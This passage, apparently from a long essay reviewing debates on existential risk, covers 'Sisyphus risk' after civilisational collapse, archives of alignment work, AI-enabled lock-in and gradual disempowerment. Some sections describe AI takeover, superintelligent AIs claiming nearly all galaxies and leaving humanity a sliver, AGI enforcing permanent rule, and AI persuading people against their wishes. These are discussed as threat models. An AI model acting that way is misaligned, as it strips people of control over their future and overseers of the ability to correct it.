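A commenter suggested comparing proportional cuts instead, because doubling the effort spent on alignment seems more likely to remove a share of the risk than a fixed number of percentage points. A proportional cut in *q* reduces the total risk more than the same cut in *p* once *q* is above 1/(2 − *p*), or about 55 per cent when *p* is 17 per cent. If *q* is only 10 per cent, halving *p* would reduce the total by about 9.2 percentage points, while halving *q* would reduce it by about 0.8. Preventing setbacks would then be the better use of resources only if halving *q* took less than about an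 eleventh of the resources needed to halve *p*.

### What a setback has to destroy

Cotton-Barratt pointed out in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies* that the draft's starting point for later setbacks kept shifting. MacAskill replied that he had missed this shift, and that concepts changing meaning partway through a text are among the things that annoy him most about writing with AI.

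In the model, a collapse adds existential risk only to the extent that people have already survived some. Suppose each run carries a 17 per cent risk, and a war destroys civilisation when people still face 7 per cent. They must then face 17 per cent again, so the war adds about 10 points. If the war comes before they have faced any of the risk, it changes the total only by making the next run harder or easier. It adds the full 17 points only if it comes after superintelligence is aligned and all the other dangers have passed.

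Commenters preferred to replace the hundred-year threshold with a test of whether any aligned superintelligence survives. This test raises *q* by counting short setbacks that destroy every aligned system, and lowers it by excluding long ones that some system survives. To account for the second effect, *q* can be calculated as the chance of a collapse multiplied by the chance that a collapse destroys every aligned system. If these are 10 and 50 per cent, *q* is 5 per cent and the added risk falls from 1.4 points to 0.7. An early disaster could be more worrying than a later one, because a year after alignment there might be only a few copies of the aligned system, all in data centres that an enemy could find.

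### Chance and ignorance

The most damaging objection came from a commenter named Simon. He compared a fair coin with a trick coin that has either two heads or two tails, when you don't know which. Either coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads on the first toss, as far as you can tell. But if the trick coin lands heads once, it will land heads every time, while the fair coin still has a 50 per cent chance of landing tails.

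Alignment could be like the trick coin. Methods much like today's may be good enough that nearly everyone who tries them carefully will succeed, or they may be hopeless, and we don't know which. In that case, a civilisation that had aligned superintelligence once could expect to do so again, and a collapse would add little risk from AI.

Ord called this a key point and added that most real cases are mixtures, in which we give some credence to several levels of chance. For example, suppose we are 90 per cent confident that each run carries a 1 per cent risk, and 10 per cent confident that it carries a 91 per cent risk. The risk on the first run is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 10 per cent.

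The chance that the case is safe and people survive the first run is 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, and the chance that it is dangerous and they survive is 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009. If people survive, the probability of the safe case therefore rises to 0.891 / 0.9, or 99 per cent. The risk in a second run is then 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.91, or about 1.9 per cent. If *q* is 10 per cent, the Sisyphus risk is less than 0.2 percentage points, compared with 0.9 points if the risk in each run were known to be 10 per cent.

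The same reasoning works for any spread of beliefs. If the average risk is *m* and the variance of our beliefs about it is *σ*², the chance of surviving the first run and failing the second is *m* − *m*² − *σ*². Dividing by the chance of surviving the first run, 1 − *m*, gives a second-run risk of *m* − *σ*²/(1 − *m*). If we know the risk exactly, *σ*² is zero and surviving the first run doesn't change our estimate. The more uncertain we are about how hard alignment is, the more a first success should lower it.

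MacAskill accepted the objection but thought it counted against present work on alignment too. If AI takeover is nearly certain or nearly impossible, and nobody can change that, alignment research achieves little. He said these weren't the interesting worlds for someone deciding what to do. Arepo disagreed in *All of Arepo's Comments + Replies*, arguing that if takeover is unlikely and nobody can affect it, the other global catastrophes become far more important.

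MacAskill's reply is a fair argument about priorities, but the objection still lowers the estimated risk. He also noted that pandemics seem more like the fair coin. Getting through one dangerous period without a devastating virus is weaker evidence about whether someone will release one in the next. The correction therefore applies mainly to the AI part of the rerun risk, which is more than half of the total in Ord's estimates.

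The correction also assumes that the second run resembles the first. The difficulty of alignment probably wouldn't change much, so a first success would be good evidence about it, but the quality of the people in charge could change completely. If the first civilisation succeeded because two rival governments happened to have patient leaders, its descendants couldn't count on the same luck. So MacAskill can expect a more dangerous second run while accepting that a first success is good news.

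Grossi (2025) draws a related distinction between risk and uncertainty in *What are the odds?*, a commentary on a classification of the ways humanity might survive AI. Grossi also warns of the philosophical limits of "linear" models of risk. MacAskill's model is about as linear as a model can be, since it multiplies a few fixed probabilities along a single path.

### Would civilisation recover at all?

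Sisyphus risk arises only if people rebuild. If they never do, the collapse is itself an existential catastrophe. Luisa Rodriguez, who has studied recovery from collapse, thinks humanity would have at least a 97 per cent chance of recovering, according to the newsletter *Future Matters* by van der Merwe and Stafforini. People invented agriculture independently several times, and the industrial revolution followed about 10,000 years later, which is quick compared with how long humans have existed. Survivors would also have tools, metal and books that the first farmers lacked. Severe and lasting environmental damage could make recovery harder.

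The history is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about industry than about agriculture. Farming began separately in several places, while the industrial revolution happened once and then spread. We can't tell from a single case how easily it would happen again, especially for people with less coal near the surface.

We can add the possibility of never recovering to MacAskill's model. If *r* is the chance of recovery and *p* is the chance that a recovered civilisation fails its second transition to superintelligence, a setback leads to existential catastrophe with probability (1 − *r*) + *rp*. With *r* at 97 per cent and *p* at 17 per cent, the total is about 19.5 per cent, of which 3 points come from never recovering and about 16.5 from failing the second transition. So if Rodriguez is right, rebuilding AI poses a much larger risk to survivors than failing to rebuild industry.

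Recovery can also mean different things. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts a catastrophe as existential only if it permanently destroys humanity, the capacity for a viable civilisation, or people's meaningful influence over their future. A recovered civilisation need not have the same technology or institutions as the old one. By this definition, a prosperous world of farms and steam engines could count as a recovery, and its people would not face a second transition to superintelligence until they had reinvented computers.

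The philosopher Nick Beckstead has argued that people who care about the long run shouldn't focus only on direct threats of extinction, because disasters that kill a large part of humanity are more likely, and civilisation might fail to recover from one or recover in a worse form. If extinction destroys the whole future and a collapse has a 19.5 per cent chance of doing so, as in the figures above, about five collapses are as bad as one extinction. A danger that was ten times as likely to cause a collapse as to cause extinction would then do most of its long-run damage through collapse. With the 1.9 per cent rerun risk from the previous example, it would take about 20 collapses to equal one extinction.

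MacAskill thinks that if a pandemic killed all humans, another species capable of building technology would probably evolve before Earth became uninhabitable. That species would also have to face the arrival of AI, with almost nothing left from us. For someone who cares about intelligent life of any kind, this makes extinction somewhat more like a collapse, but the new species might take tens of millions of years to evolve and might have values very unlike ours.

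### Earlier models of repeated collapse

Arepo had earlier published three models of what happens to a civilisation that may collapse many times. He objected that most discussions cover only whether people would recover once. He wanted to know whether they would eventually settle other star systems, which he treated as equivalent to existential security.

Each model is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. After a catastrophe, people might spend years struggling to survive. They might then live in a preindustrial society, rebuild industry, and enter the time of perils again. From there they could go extinct, collapse or found self-sufficient colonies on other planets. A multiplanetary civilisation could still return to an earlier state, but the extinct and interstellar states are permanent in the models.

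In the simplest version, the probabilities are the same in every cycle. Suppose, for illustration, that a civilisation in the time of perils has a 70 per cent chance of reaching safety, a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 20 per cent chance of collapse, and that 97 per cent of collapsed civilisations get back to the time of perils. Its chance of eventually reaching safety, *V*, satisfies *V* = 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.97 × *V*, so *V* is about 87 per cent. Just after a collapse, the chance is about 84 per cent. The collapse lowers it by only 3 per cent as much as extinction would, because the civilisation still had to get through the time of perils anyway.

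Arepo's second version lets the probabilities change with each collapse, because every civilisation uses the easiest resources first. He thought that the first society to rebuild would probably still find coal, but that later ones might not find enough to be worth mining. Phosphorus for fertiliser, he thought, could run out around the second or third rebuilding. If 80 per cent of civilisations recover from a first collapse, half from a second and none from a third, and the other figures stay the same, the chance of success is 82 per cent before any collapse and 62 per cent after the first. That loss of 20 percentage points is about a quarter of the 82 points lost in an extinction.

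If resources limit the number of attempts, a nuclear war could be worse than a pandemic that kills as many people, because the war would burn and scatter materials that a pandemic would leave intact. Small but lasting harms matter more if humanity has hundreds of attempts. Toxic metals, for example, could do great damage in total even if they lowered each later civilisation's chances by only a fraction of a per cent.

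The third version divides the time of perils into years of progress, so it can include much smaller setbacks. In Arepo's example, a depression sets progress back ten years while the yearly risk of collapse is 0.2 per cent, which adds about 2 percentage points to the chance of collapse. If a collapse lowers the chance of long-term success by a fifth, the depression reduces the future's expected value by about 0.4 per cent. He gave these numbers only to show that ordinary disasters might matter a little.

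Arepo guessed that some plausible assumptions would make a collapse nearly as bad as extinction, but his post contained no estimates that show this. It also left out changes in values and treated AI crudely. The structure of his calculator is more useful here than his guess. He later remarked that the calculator models MacAskill's concerns quite well if you replace its "multiplanetary" state with "post-AGI".

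The substitution works because in both states people have passed one great danger but can still fall back. It also makes a collapse worse, since people who had almost reached safety would see their chances drop to 84 or 62 per cent in the examples above. But the old probabilities can't simply carry over, because colonies are protected by the distance between them, while several aligned superintelligences on one planet might fail in the same war.

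Arepo also wondered what people should conclude if humanity reached its hundredth civilisation without dying out or leaving the solar system. They should surely think that both outcomes were unlikely in any one cycle. He eventually decided that we shouldn't build such future lessons into our present estimates, but the example with the 1 and 91 per cent risks suggests that we should. To estimate today how dangerous a second run would be, we have to consider the cases where people survived the first, and in most of those the danger was low all along.

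### Would the solution survive?

The added risk depends heavily on whether a rebuilt civilisation could use its predecessor's work on alignment. MacAskill was pessimistic about this unless people prepared in advance. Solid-state drives may begin to lose data after a few years without power. Hard drives last longer, but their moving parts wear out. Even if the files survived, someone would need compatible chips and software to use them. Researchers also know much that isn't in any file, such as which training methods worked in practice and how to interpret a worrying result. If a catastrophe killed 99 per cent of people, very few alignment researchers would survive, and they would be busy finding food.

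Several commenters were more hopeful about storage. One compared digital data to DNA, which outlasts every individual because organisms keep copying it. A few gigabytes of papers cost almost nothing to copy, so people can keep moving the data to new storage devices for as long as they can make them. Another commenter thought the most important ideas behind modern AI would fit into a small book, if its readers were willing to do a lot of work to apply them.

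A third commenter pointed out that survivors would have a strong reason to search old drives, and would probably go to great trouble to read them. Anyone who could learn which technologies were about to succeed could become very rich, and historians would be fascinated by a civilisation more advanced than their own. Survivors would also know early on that their ancestors had built something like AGI, and could prepare for it politically long before it arrived.

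A civilisation that had aligned superintelligence could save the systems themselves as well as papers about them. One commenter expected survivors to keep some systems running on old hardware for the first couple of decades, and to use their advice to move the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to longer-lasting media and keep making enough chips. This would work only if some data centres and their power supplies survived, but it would avoid most of the problems MacAskill listed.

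Storing the weights doesn't look very hard in principle. GitHub's archive in an Arctic mine holds 21 terabytes of software on 186 reels of film designed to last for centuries. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would fill about nine reels. Survivors would need scanners and computers to read the film, but repeating the AI transition would also require very powerful computers, so by the time anyone needed the old weights, people should be able to read and run them.

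People who found stored model weights after a collapse would still have to know which ones to trust. A vault might hold a well-aligned system, an early failure and a military model built for a government that no longer exists. The finders could use careful records to tell them apart, but they would need some way to test whether the records were true. Otherwise, switching on an inherited superintelligence could be as dangerous as building a new one.

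Peter Salib distinguished preserving alignment knowledge from rediscovering it. If the methods that align AI closely resemble those that make it capable, as some methods based on reinforcement learning (training by reward) do, then people who can build superintelligence will probably be able to align it. Alignment papers from before the collapse would then hardly matter. They would matter most if alignment depended on a difficult insight that one civilisation happened to have and the next might miss.

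Cotton-Barratt thought the important question was how much alignment knowledge people lost compared with knowledge of how to build AI. Losing only alignment knowledge could be worse than losing both, since people could then build powerful systems before they could control them. But he also wondered whether keeping the knowledge of how to build AI might help, because alignment researchers learn more when they have capable systems to study. This could matter if a shortage of chips, rather than ideas, slowed the second civilisation down.

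### Archives and refuges

If MacAskill's pessimism is even partly right, a cheap archive could be worthwhile. He suggests recording the main results on acid-free paper, microfilm or etched metal, which can last for centuries and be read with only simple tools, and keeping copies in several places. When a commenter asked whether printing AI safety papers and putting them somewhere safe was a dumb idea, MacAskill answered that it might do a great deal of good for very little money. Another commenter had already built a similar downloadable archive but hadn't updated it for a couple of years.

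With the model's main figures, an archive that made the second run a tenth less dangerous would lower total existential risk by about 0.14 points, an excellent return on a few million dollars. The tenth is a guess, though, and an archive made today might not achieve it, because it would contain only research from before alignment was solved. The best time to make one is just after alignment succeeds, when there is a solution to record and perhaps an aligned superintelligence to write the instructions. One commenter doubted that an archive would make much difference, because he found it hard to imagine a civilisation failing because it lacked our main insights.

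An archive off Earth would survive more kinds of disaster. Van der Merwe and Stafforini describe a proposal by Carson Ezell, Alexandre Lazarian and Abraham Loeb to build a data store on the Moon as part of the first settlements there. It would keep a constantly updated copy of books, articles, genetic information and satellite images. Ezell, Lazarian and Loeb thought this was possible with present technology and would help lunar settlers rebuild civilisation after a disaster on Earth.

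Refuges could preserve skills as well as records. MacAskill imagines secure, well-supplied sites where people could wait out a global catastrophe and keep advanced technology working. If one of them kept an aligned superintelligence running, there would be no second run, so the refuge would lower *q* itself. A refuge that saved only a library and some engineers would make the second run shorter and perhaps safer. Keeping the superintelligence running would be far more valuable, but it would require power, spare chips and protection from anyone who might want to capture the AI.

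Archives and refuges also preserve information that could be misused. Detailed instructions for building AI might help a desperate or warlike society reach the dangerous stage sooner. An archive's designers could put the safety lessons in plain text at the front and make the rest readable only with advanced equipment, though a determined government would eventually read that too.

### Saving money for later

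Donors who think the transition is the one decisive period have a strong reason to spend everything before it. MacAskill argues that Sisyphus risk weakens this reason, because preventing setbacks would still be valuable afterwards. Donors could leave some of their money in endowments or in institutions built to keep their values and influence for decades. A commenter concluded more broadly that reducing existential risk at any one time matters somewhat less if civilisation gets several attempts.

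Ord added that the world becomes more valuable to protect as it gets through the danger, though he didn't think the effect was huge. If the transition carries a 10 per cent existential risk, a world that still has to face it is worth nine-tenths as much, in expectation, as one that has come through. Preventing the same disaster after the transition would therefore save about 11 per cent more expected value than preventing it before.

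The same commenter had two doubts about saving. Aligned AGI would probably make the world enormously rich, so there might be plenty of money for safety without the savings. And if a collapse destroyed that wealth, it would probably destroy the savings as well.

The first doubt depends on who becomes rich. If the owners of AI won't pay for pandemic defences in countries they don't care about, a fund that pays for them could still do a lot of good, especially if it held shares in the companies that grew fastest. The second doubt is a good reason not to save money for use after a collapse, when food, tools and working computers would be worth more than shares. It doesn't apply to money that donors spend on preventing a collapse.

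Cotton-Barratt thought that the draft's practical conclusions pointed in the right direction but might not be hugely important. That seems right for donations. With *q* at 10 per cent, reducing the first-run risk by one percentage point is still worth about as much as reducing the chance of a later setback by six, and donors can work on the first-run risk only during the first run. It would make sense for a few donors to keep some money back and for most to spend it now.

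## Would lasting harms short of collapse still matter?

A disaster can change what comes afterwards even if it leaves civilisation's technology intact. For instance, a government might respond to an epidemic by setting up a surveillance state and never dismantle it. Nobody would have to build superintelligence again, so the harm would affect the far future only if it lasted.

Suppose civilisation survives for a million years after the transition and every year is equally valuable. Institutions that made life 1 per cent worse for a century would then do as much harm as losing one year. If they made life 1 per cent worse until the end, the harm would equal losing 10,000 years, which is also the expected loss from a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of immediate extinction. Usually nobody knows in advance whether a harm will last. If this one would probably fade within a century but had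 a 10 per cent chance of becoming permanent, the expected loss would be about 1,000 years, nearly all of it from the possibility that the harm becomes permanent.

The comparison could fail if no realistic future is only slightly worse than the best one, or if every harm except extinction eventually fades.

### Superb or nearly worthless

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) calls the first possibility the dichotomy of value. On this view, possible futures fall into two clusters, one with almost no value and one with some very high value, and nothing people do can lead to a future outside both clusters. The dichotomy is about how good futures are, whereas the case for an all-or-nothing transition is mostly about what will happen.

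If the dichotomy holds, it supports Maxipok, Bostrom's rule that people who want to do the most good impartially should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Forethought tests the rule with a hypothetical case in which terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1 per cent risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but its authoritarian control would make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable for ever. If a surviving civilisation without this government is worth 1, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it. Following Maxipok would still mean choosing the government. The two options would be equally good if the permanent loss were 1 per cent.

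One reason to believe in the dichotomy is Bostrom's suggestion that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible course. Forethought gives the counterexample of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments in case they changed his mind.

Bostrom's suggestion has an economic version. People's selfish wants run out as they get richer, but their wish to do good may not, so the enormously rich would spend nearly everything on doing good. But some people might want to collect galaxies, and some might build endless temples to their god. A forum commenter replied that people who want to do whatever is right would come to agree once they pooled their evidence. The commenter conceded that pooling evidence wouldn't produce agreement if one person simply wanted to help chickens and another wanted to help cows. Most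 people's moral concerns seem closer to that case.

Another argument is that value has an upper limit, and that a peaceful society of 100 billion happy people would be close to it. The limit would have to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to reach, but high enough that the present world is far below it. Badness doesn't seem to have a matching limit, since ten times as much torture is plausibly ten times as bad, so surviving civilisations could be anything from slightly bad to appalling.

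The last argument is that the best use of resources might be more than a thousand times as valuable as almost any other likely use. If so, a civilisation that didn't pursue it would achieve almost nothing by comparison. There is some evidence that experiences differ this much. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and in one survey over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as the next. But perceived brightness and loudness rise only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, which suggests that extremes of feeling may be less extreme than their causes. Forethought stays agnostic, which seems right because surveys of human experiences provide little evidence about the best use of a galaxy.

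Even if the best use is that much better, the future could have almost any value, because different groups may divide up the universe. If one group controls 30 per cent of the galaxies and uses them in the best way, while everyone else gets a thousandth as much value from each of theirs, the future is worth just over 30 per cent of the maximum. If the first group's share rises to 31 per cent, the future improves by about one percentage point, even though nobody has prevented an existential catastrophe. If a cruel group holds a tenth of the galaxies and creates suffering as intense as the first group's happiness, the total falls to about 20 per cent.

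A commenter objected that a division among vast numbers of groups would have the opposite effect. The groups' differences would average out, so most futures would be about equally good, and survival until the division would again be what mattered. The objection works if the groups' values vary independently, but not if the groups all descend from one or two superpowers, because whatever shaped those powers would shape every group.

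### A weaker version

Another commenter thought Forethought had attacked a stronger claim than Bostrom made, since Bostrom had called Maxipok at best a rule of thumb. The commenter proposed a weaker dichotomy, in which most things that could permanently keep civilisation from the best outcomes would leave it less than a tenth as good as it might have been, and so would count as existential catastrophes. This allows for exceptions, such as a universe split evenly between a civilisation that uses it well and one that doesn't.

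This weaker version is much easier to believe, but it mostly reclassifies lasting harms as existential catastrophes, and they still matter under that name. If a permanent dictatorship is an existential catastrophe, then a war that makes one more likely adds to existential risk, even if the war kills few people and destroys no technology. The remaining disagreement is about smaller permanent losses of, say, 5 per cent, which the weaker version treats as rare.

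How rare such harms are depends on what counts as a loss. One forum essay, which its author no longer endorses, imagined a bargain in which almost everyone on Earth lives better than anyone has so far for ten billion years, but nobody ever uses resources outside the solar system. The author expected today's leaders to accept gladly, but thought wiser versions of them would probably call it the greatest catastrophe ever. Someone who doesn't think more happy lives make the world better would side with today's leaders.

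Maxipok also has a practical advantage. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values should last.

### How a harm could become permanent

History gives good reason to expect harms to fade. Dictators die, empires lose wars, and children reject their parents' beliefs. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that AGI could end much of this change.

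He draws on *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They say lock-in happens when a feature of civilisation whose long-run future was very uncertain becomes limited to a much smaller range of possibilities. The feature can still keep changing, as in a society stuck in an endless cycle of booms and busts.

A government that wanted its constitution to last forever could train an AGI to understand and enforce it. It would put this AGI in charge of the army and police, or build military and police robots to obey the constitution, and would store copies of the AGI in several places. As working versions learned and changed, officials or machines could reload the original to check whether the newer versions still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. Two rival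 countries could enforce a treaty the same way.

A small group could also keep control by outliving everyone who might replace it. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the army and the police with himself. Rulers could also design the next generation, whether AIs or children, to approve of them, and would have little need for secret police. A zealot could even remove his own capacity to doubt his religion, and others might do the same under social pressure.

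The first division of space could also last if star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, since whoever gets a system first may keep it. Defence may be easier because an attacker would have to cross enormous distances, and a defender could surround the system with clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. Letting settlers keep whatever they reach first would then favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. MacAskill estimates that launching small probes to every reachable galaxy would take about as much energy as the Sun puts out in minutes or hours, so settlement could begin soon after AI starts to improve itself rapidly.

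None of these methods has to exist when a regime takes power. A government that can hold on for ten years may use that time to secure the next 20 years, and then use those 20 to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it leads to permanent rule depends on how quickly the regime's risk of losing power shrinks. If that risk stayed at 10 per cent in every period, the regime would eventually fall. If it started at 10 per cent and halved each period, the regime would have about an 81 per cent chance of lasting indefinitely.

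There are reasons to doubt how much could be locked in. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as one of the two weakest points in his case that this could be the most important century in history, and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". He wrote that before *AGI and Lock-in* appeared. A commenter on Forethought's work raised a harder problem. An AGI with fixed goals would still learn about the world, and new knowledge could change what its concepts mean. Even if Madison and Hamilton could be consulted, for example, they might have no settled view on whether a copied mind gets a vote. A constitution could therefore last forever while its effects changed a great deal. A ruling group could more plausibly keep its power than fix every consequence of using it.

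MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that fall to causes other than human extinction and AI takeover. He bases this on personal judgement rather than a model.

His argument about consistency is more persuasive. Some people say only extinction has lasting effects, yet give priority to preventing AI takeover. But an AI that killed everyone would probably go on to build a civilisation of its own. To call that outcome worse than human survival, they have to claim they can tell which of two civilisations will be better in the distant future. If they can compare human and AI civilisations in this way, they need to explain why nobody can compare a democracy and a tyranny.

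### Power and gradual disempowerment

Concentrated power is the clearest candidate for a permanent harm, because a ruler with aligned AI would have the means and motive to make that power last. An obedient AI would not leak information, resign or refuse orders, which human officials sometimes do. People who become dictators are also more likely than most to be sadistic or psychopathic, and even a well-meaning dictator would hear few opposing arguments.

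A harm could also spread without anyone seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour. States need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so they educate their citizens and make concessions to them. States funded by oil need their citizens less and tend to be less accountable to them.

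If AI becomes better and cheaper at nearly every job, companies that keep humans in charge lose to companies that don't, and governments that tax AI profits stop depending on workers for revenue. People might ask the state to share out the profits, but they would then depend for their income on a state that no longer needed their taxes. Companies could also spend their growing wealth on lobbying and changing public opinion.

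Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever but have less and less say over the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford food and land because AI systems can pay more. This loss of power could be permanent because people could no longer reverse it through strikes, elections or the threat of revolt.

People as a whole could lose influence this way even if every AI system did exactly what its company or ministry wanted. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems isn't enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

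Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out resistance and conflict. People act on what they expect. Depositors who fear that a bank will fail, for example, can ruin a sound one by rushing to withdraw their money. Fear of losing influence to AI could likewise cause mass movements, bans or violence well before people lose it.

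The criticism suggests that a smooth slide into irrelevance is less likely, but not that the future is safer, because people's resistance could turn into a civil war. Resistance would also work best early, while employers and armies still needed people, but a population that was getting richer every year might not see the need for it until later.

### A comfortable sliver of the universe

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, the forum writer Vladimir Nesov argues that superintelligent AIs will probably take almost all of the roughly four billion galaxies within reach and leave humanity a tiny share, on which people could live extremely well. The AIs would have no use for human labour, so they would have no reason to exploit people as farmers exploit animals. To leave humanity that share, they would need only a little goodwill, like that of people who would save an octopus civilisation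 from dying out if doing so took almost no resources.

One reader called this balance very fragile because humanity would die out if the AIs cared slightly less, and the AIs would share real power if they cared slightly more. Another pointed out that Earth needs only a tiny part of the Sun's light, but that billionaires don't give strangers a few dollars just because they would never miss the money. Nesov accepts that the argument fails without some goodwill and suggests that training AI on human writing may supply it.

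AIs that take nearly everything for themselves aren't aligned in the full sense, so this outcome wouldn't be a successful transition. It would count as an existential catastrophe, though the people living through it might have no complaints. It therefore fits the weaker version of the dichotomy.

### Moral error, animals and digital minds

In *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog worries less about extinction than about a rich and secure civilisation that does terrible things. Nearly every past society committed atrocities that it regarded as normal, and it would be suspicious if ours were an exception. Farms now treat tens of billions of animals in ways that would put someone in prison if the animals were dogs.

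Bentham's Bulldog expects wild animal suffering to be harder to end than farmed animal suffering. Most people dislike factory farms and would give them up if they easily could, but they want to preserve nature, where most animals die young and painfully. People who settled other planets might take whole ecosystems with them.

Digital minds could be a larger problem. Nobody knows whether AI systems can be conscious, and their owners would have a financial reason to assume that they can't. Suppose there were 1,000 digital minds for each of eight billion people, and a 1 per cent chance that they were all conscious and miserable. Owners might never investigate such a small chance, but the expected number of miserable minds would be 80 billion, ten times the human population.

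A civilisation could also err by omission. Many theories in population ethics imply that it is good to create happy people. On these theories, a civilisation that didn't create them would miss most of the value it could have had. Other theories deny this, and the best world according to one theory can be terrible according to another. So almost everyone who holds a definite moral view should expect the future to go wrong by their own standards.

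Bentham's Bulldog concludes that moral errors will reduce expected value more than extinction will, but doesn't give a calculation. There is strong historical evidence that societies make such errors. The evidence that the errors last is weaker, since many countries that once defended slavery later abolished it. The pessimistic conclusion therefore depends on future errors becoming locked in, so that they can't be corrected later.

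### Many smaller failures

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works for OpenAI, thinks that if the arrival of AGI goes badly, there will probably be no single cause. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he calls this the "hot mess" scenario and compares it to the First World War, which none of the parties intended to become a four-year global conflict.

In his example, people blame AI for heavy job losses, and the backlash slows the building of data centres. Computing power becomes scarce, so companies keep it for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The US government panics and restricts new models to national security and to research inside the AI companies. Rumours spread about what the secret systems can do, and China starts its own secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has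 a large but temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

Analysts who rated each of these events separately might dismiss them all. Suppose the chance of a great war starts at 1 per cent and each of five setbacks multiplies it by 1.5. One setback alone would raise the chance to only 1.5 per cent, but all five would raise it to about 7.6 per cent. These numbers are invented, and in reality some setbacks would cancel others out.

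Barak also points out that a remedy for one danger can make another worse. Restricting the best models to trusted users may stop a terrorist, but it also concentrates power in those users' hands. He still thinks the coming years will more likely than not be very good. His scenario takes place mostly before aligned superintelligence exists, but the restrictions and secret programmes in it could determine who controls superintelligence when it arrives.

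### Would aligned AI correct the errors?

A value-aligned superintelligence should be good at finding moral errors. Without being asked, it could investigate whether digital minds suffer, explain the evidence to their owners and suggest ways to do the same work without suffering. This is a strong reply for errors that come from ignorance.

Some corrections would also become easier, because even weak moral motivation is enough when doing the right thing requires no sacrifice. People who are too fond of meat to give it up for an animal's sake might happily eat an identical product made without animal suffering.

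Other corrections would require great sacrifices from the people in charge. A dictator would have to give up power, and a company might have to free the workforce that made it rich. An intent-aligned AI would help them keep what they had, and would stop raising the subject if they told it to. Forethought adds that rulers who knew that moral arguments would change their minds might arrange never to hear them, or irreversibly commit their resources to a purpose. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that even decent leaders would listen if their AI advised them to fill the universe with happy digital minds.

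Developers could try to avoid this by building an AI that presses its moral conclusions on people even if they don't want to hear them. But an AI persuasive enough to improve everyone's values could also corrupt them, and people might not be able to tell which it was doing. Forethought prefers measures that let people correct mistakes later, such as treaties that lapse unless governments renew them. Such measures would work only while no government was strong enough to ignore them.

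### How a disaster could change later values

A disaster could also change the values of the society that follows it. This is MacAskill's main reason for thinking that the trajectory impact of a collapse may be at least as large as its existential impact. If a collapse exposes people again to a 17 per cent risk they had already survived, it removes 17 per cent of the future's expected value. For a change in values to matter as much, the civilisation that eventually succeeded would have to be about a fifth better or worse than the one it replaced, since the 0.83 chance of surviving the repeated risk multiplied by 0.205 is about 0.17.

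MacAskill has two reasons to expect the society that follows a catastrophe to be worse than the one before it. First, the present world is unusually liberal and democratic, so a society that started afresh would probably be less so. Second, a world government could prevent many disasters, so a catastrophe after AGI is more likely to strike a free and divided world than an authoritarian one. It would therefore more often destroy something worth keeping.

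He is still unsure whether a collapse would make the future better or worse. Colleagues have challenged his argument, and he admits that people like him have obvious reasons to believe their own society is unusually good. A collapse could also destroy a tyranny that would otherwise have lasted forever. One commenter on his draft added that people rebuilding after a collapse can see which institutions failed and replace them, which is often impossible in a society that survives.

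The direction of the effect probably depends on the disaster. A nuclear war would probably do the most damage in North America and Europe, leaving a smaller share of the world's democracies standing. A pandemic might spare isolated countries whatever their politics. What people do afterwards also matters, because survivors with enough food have less reason to kill one another and may keep more humane values as a result. Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* considers how such effects could change international cooperation, how humane people's morals are and the race to develop technology, and allows that the changes could be good or bad.

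Smaller disasters could also change values if they came at the wrong time. An epidemic that killed 50 million people today might lead to ten years of harsh emergency laws, which a later government would repeal. If the epidemic came just after the transition, frightened voters might let an aligned AI enforce the same laws, and whoever controlled the AI might never let anyone repeal them.
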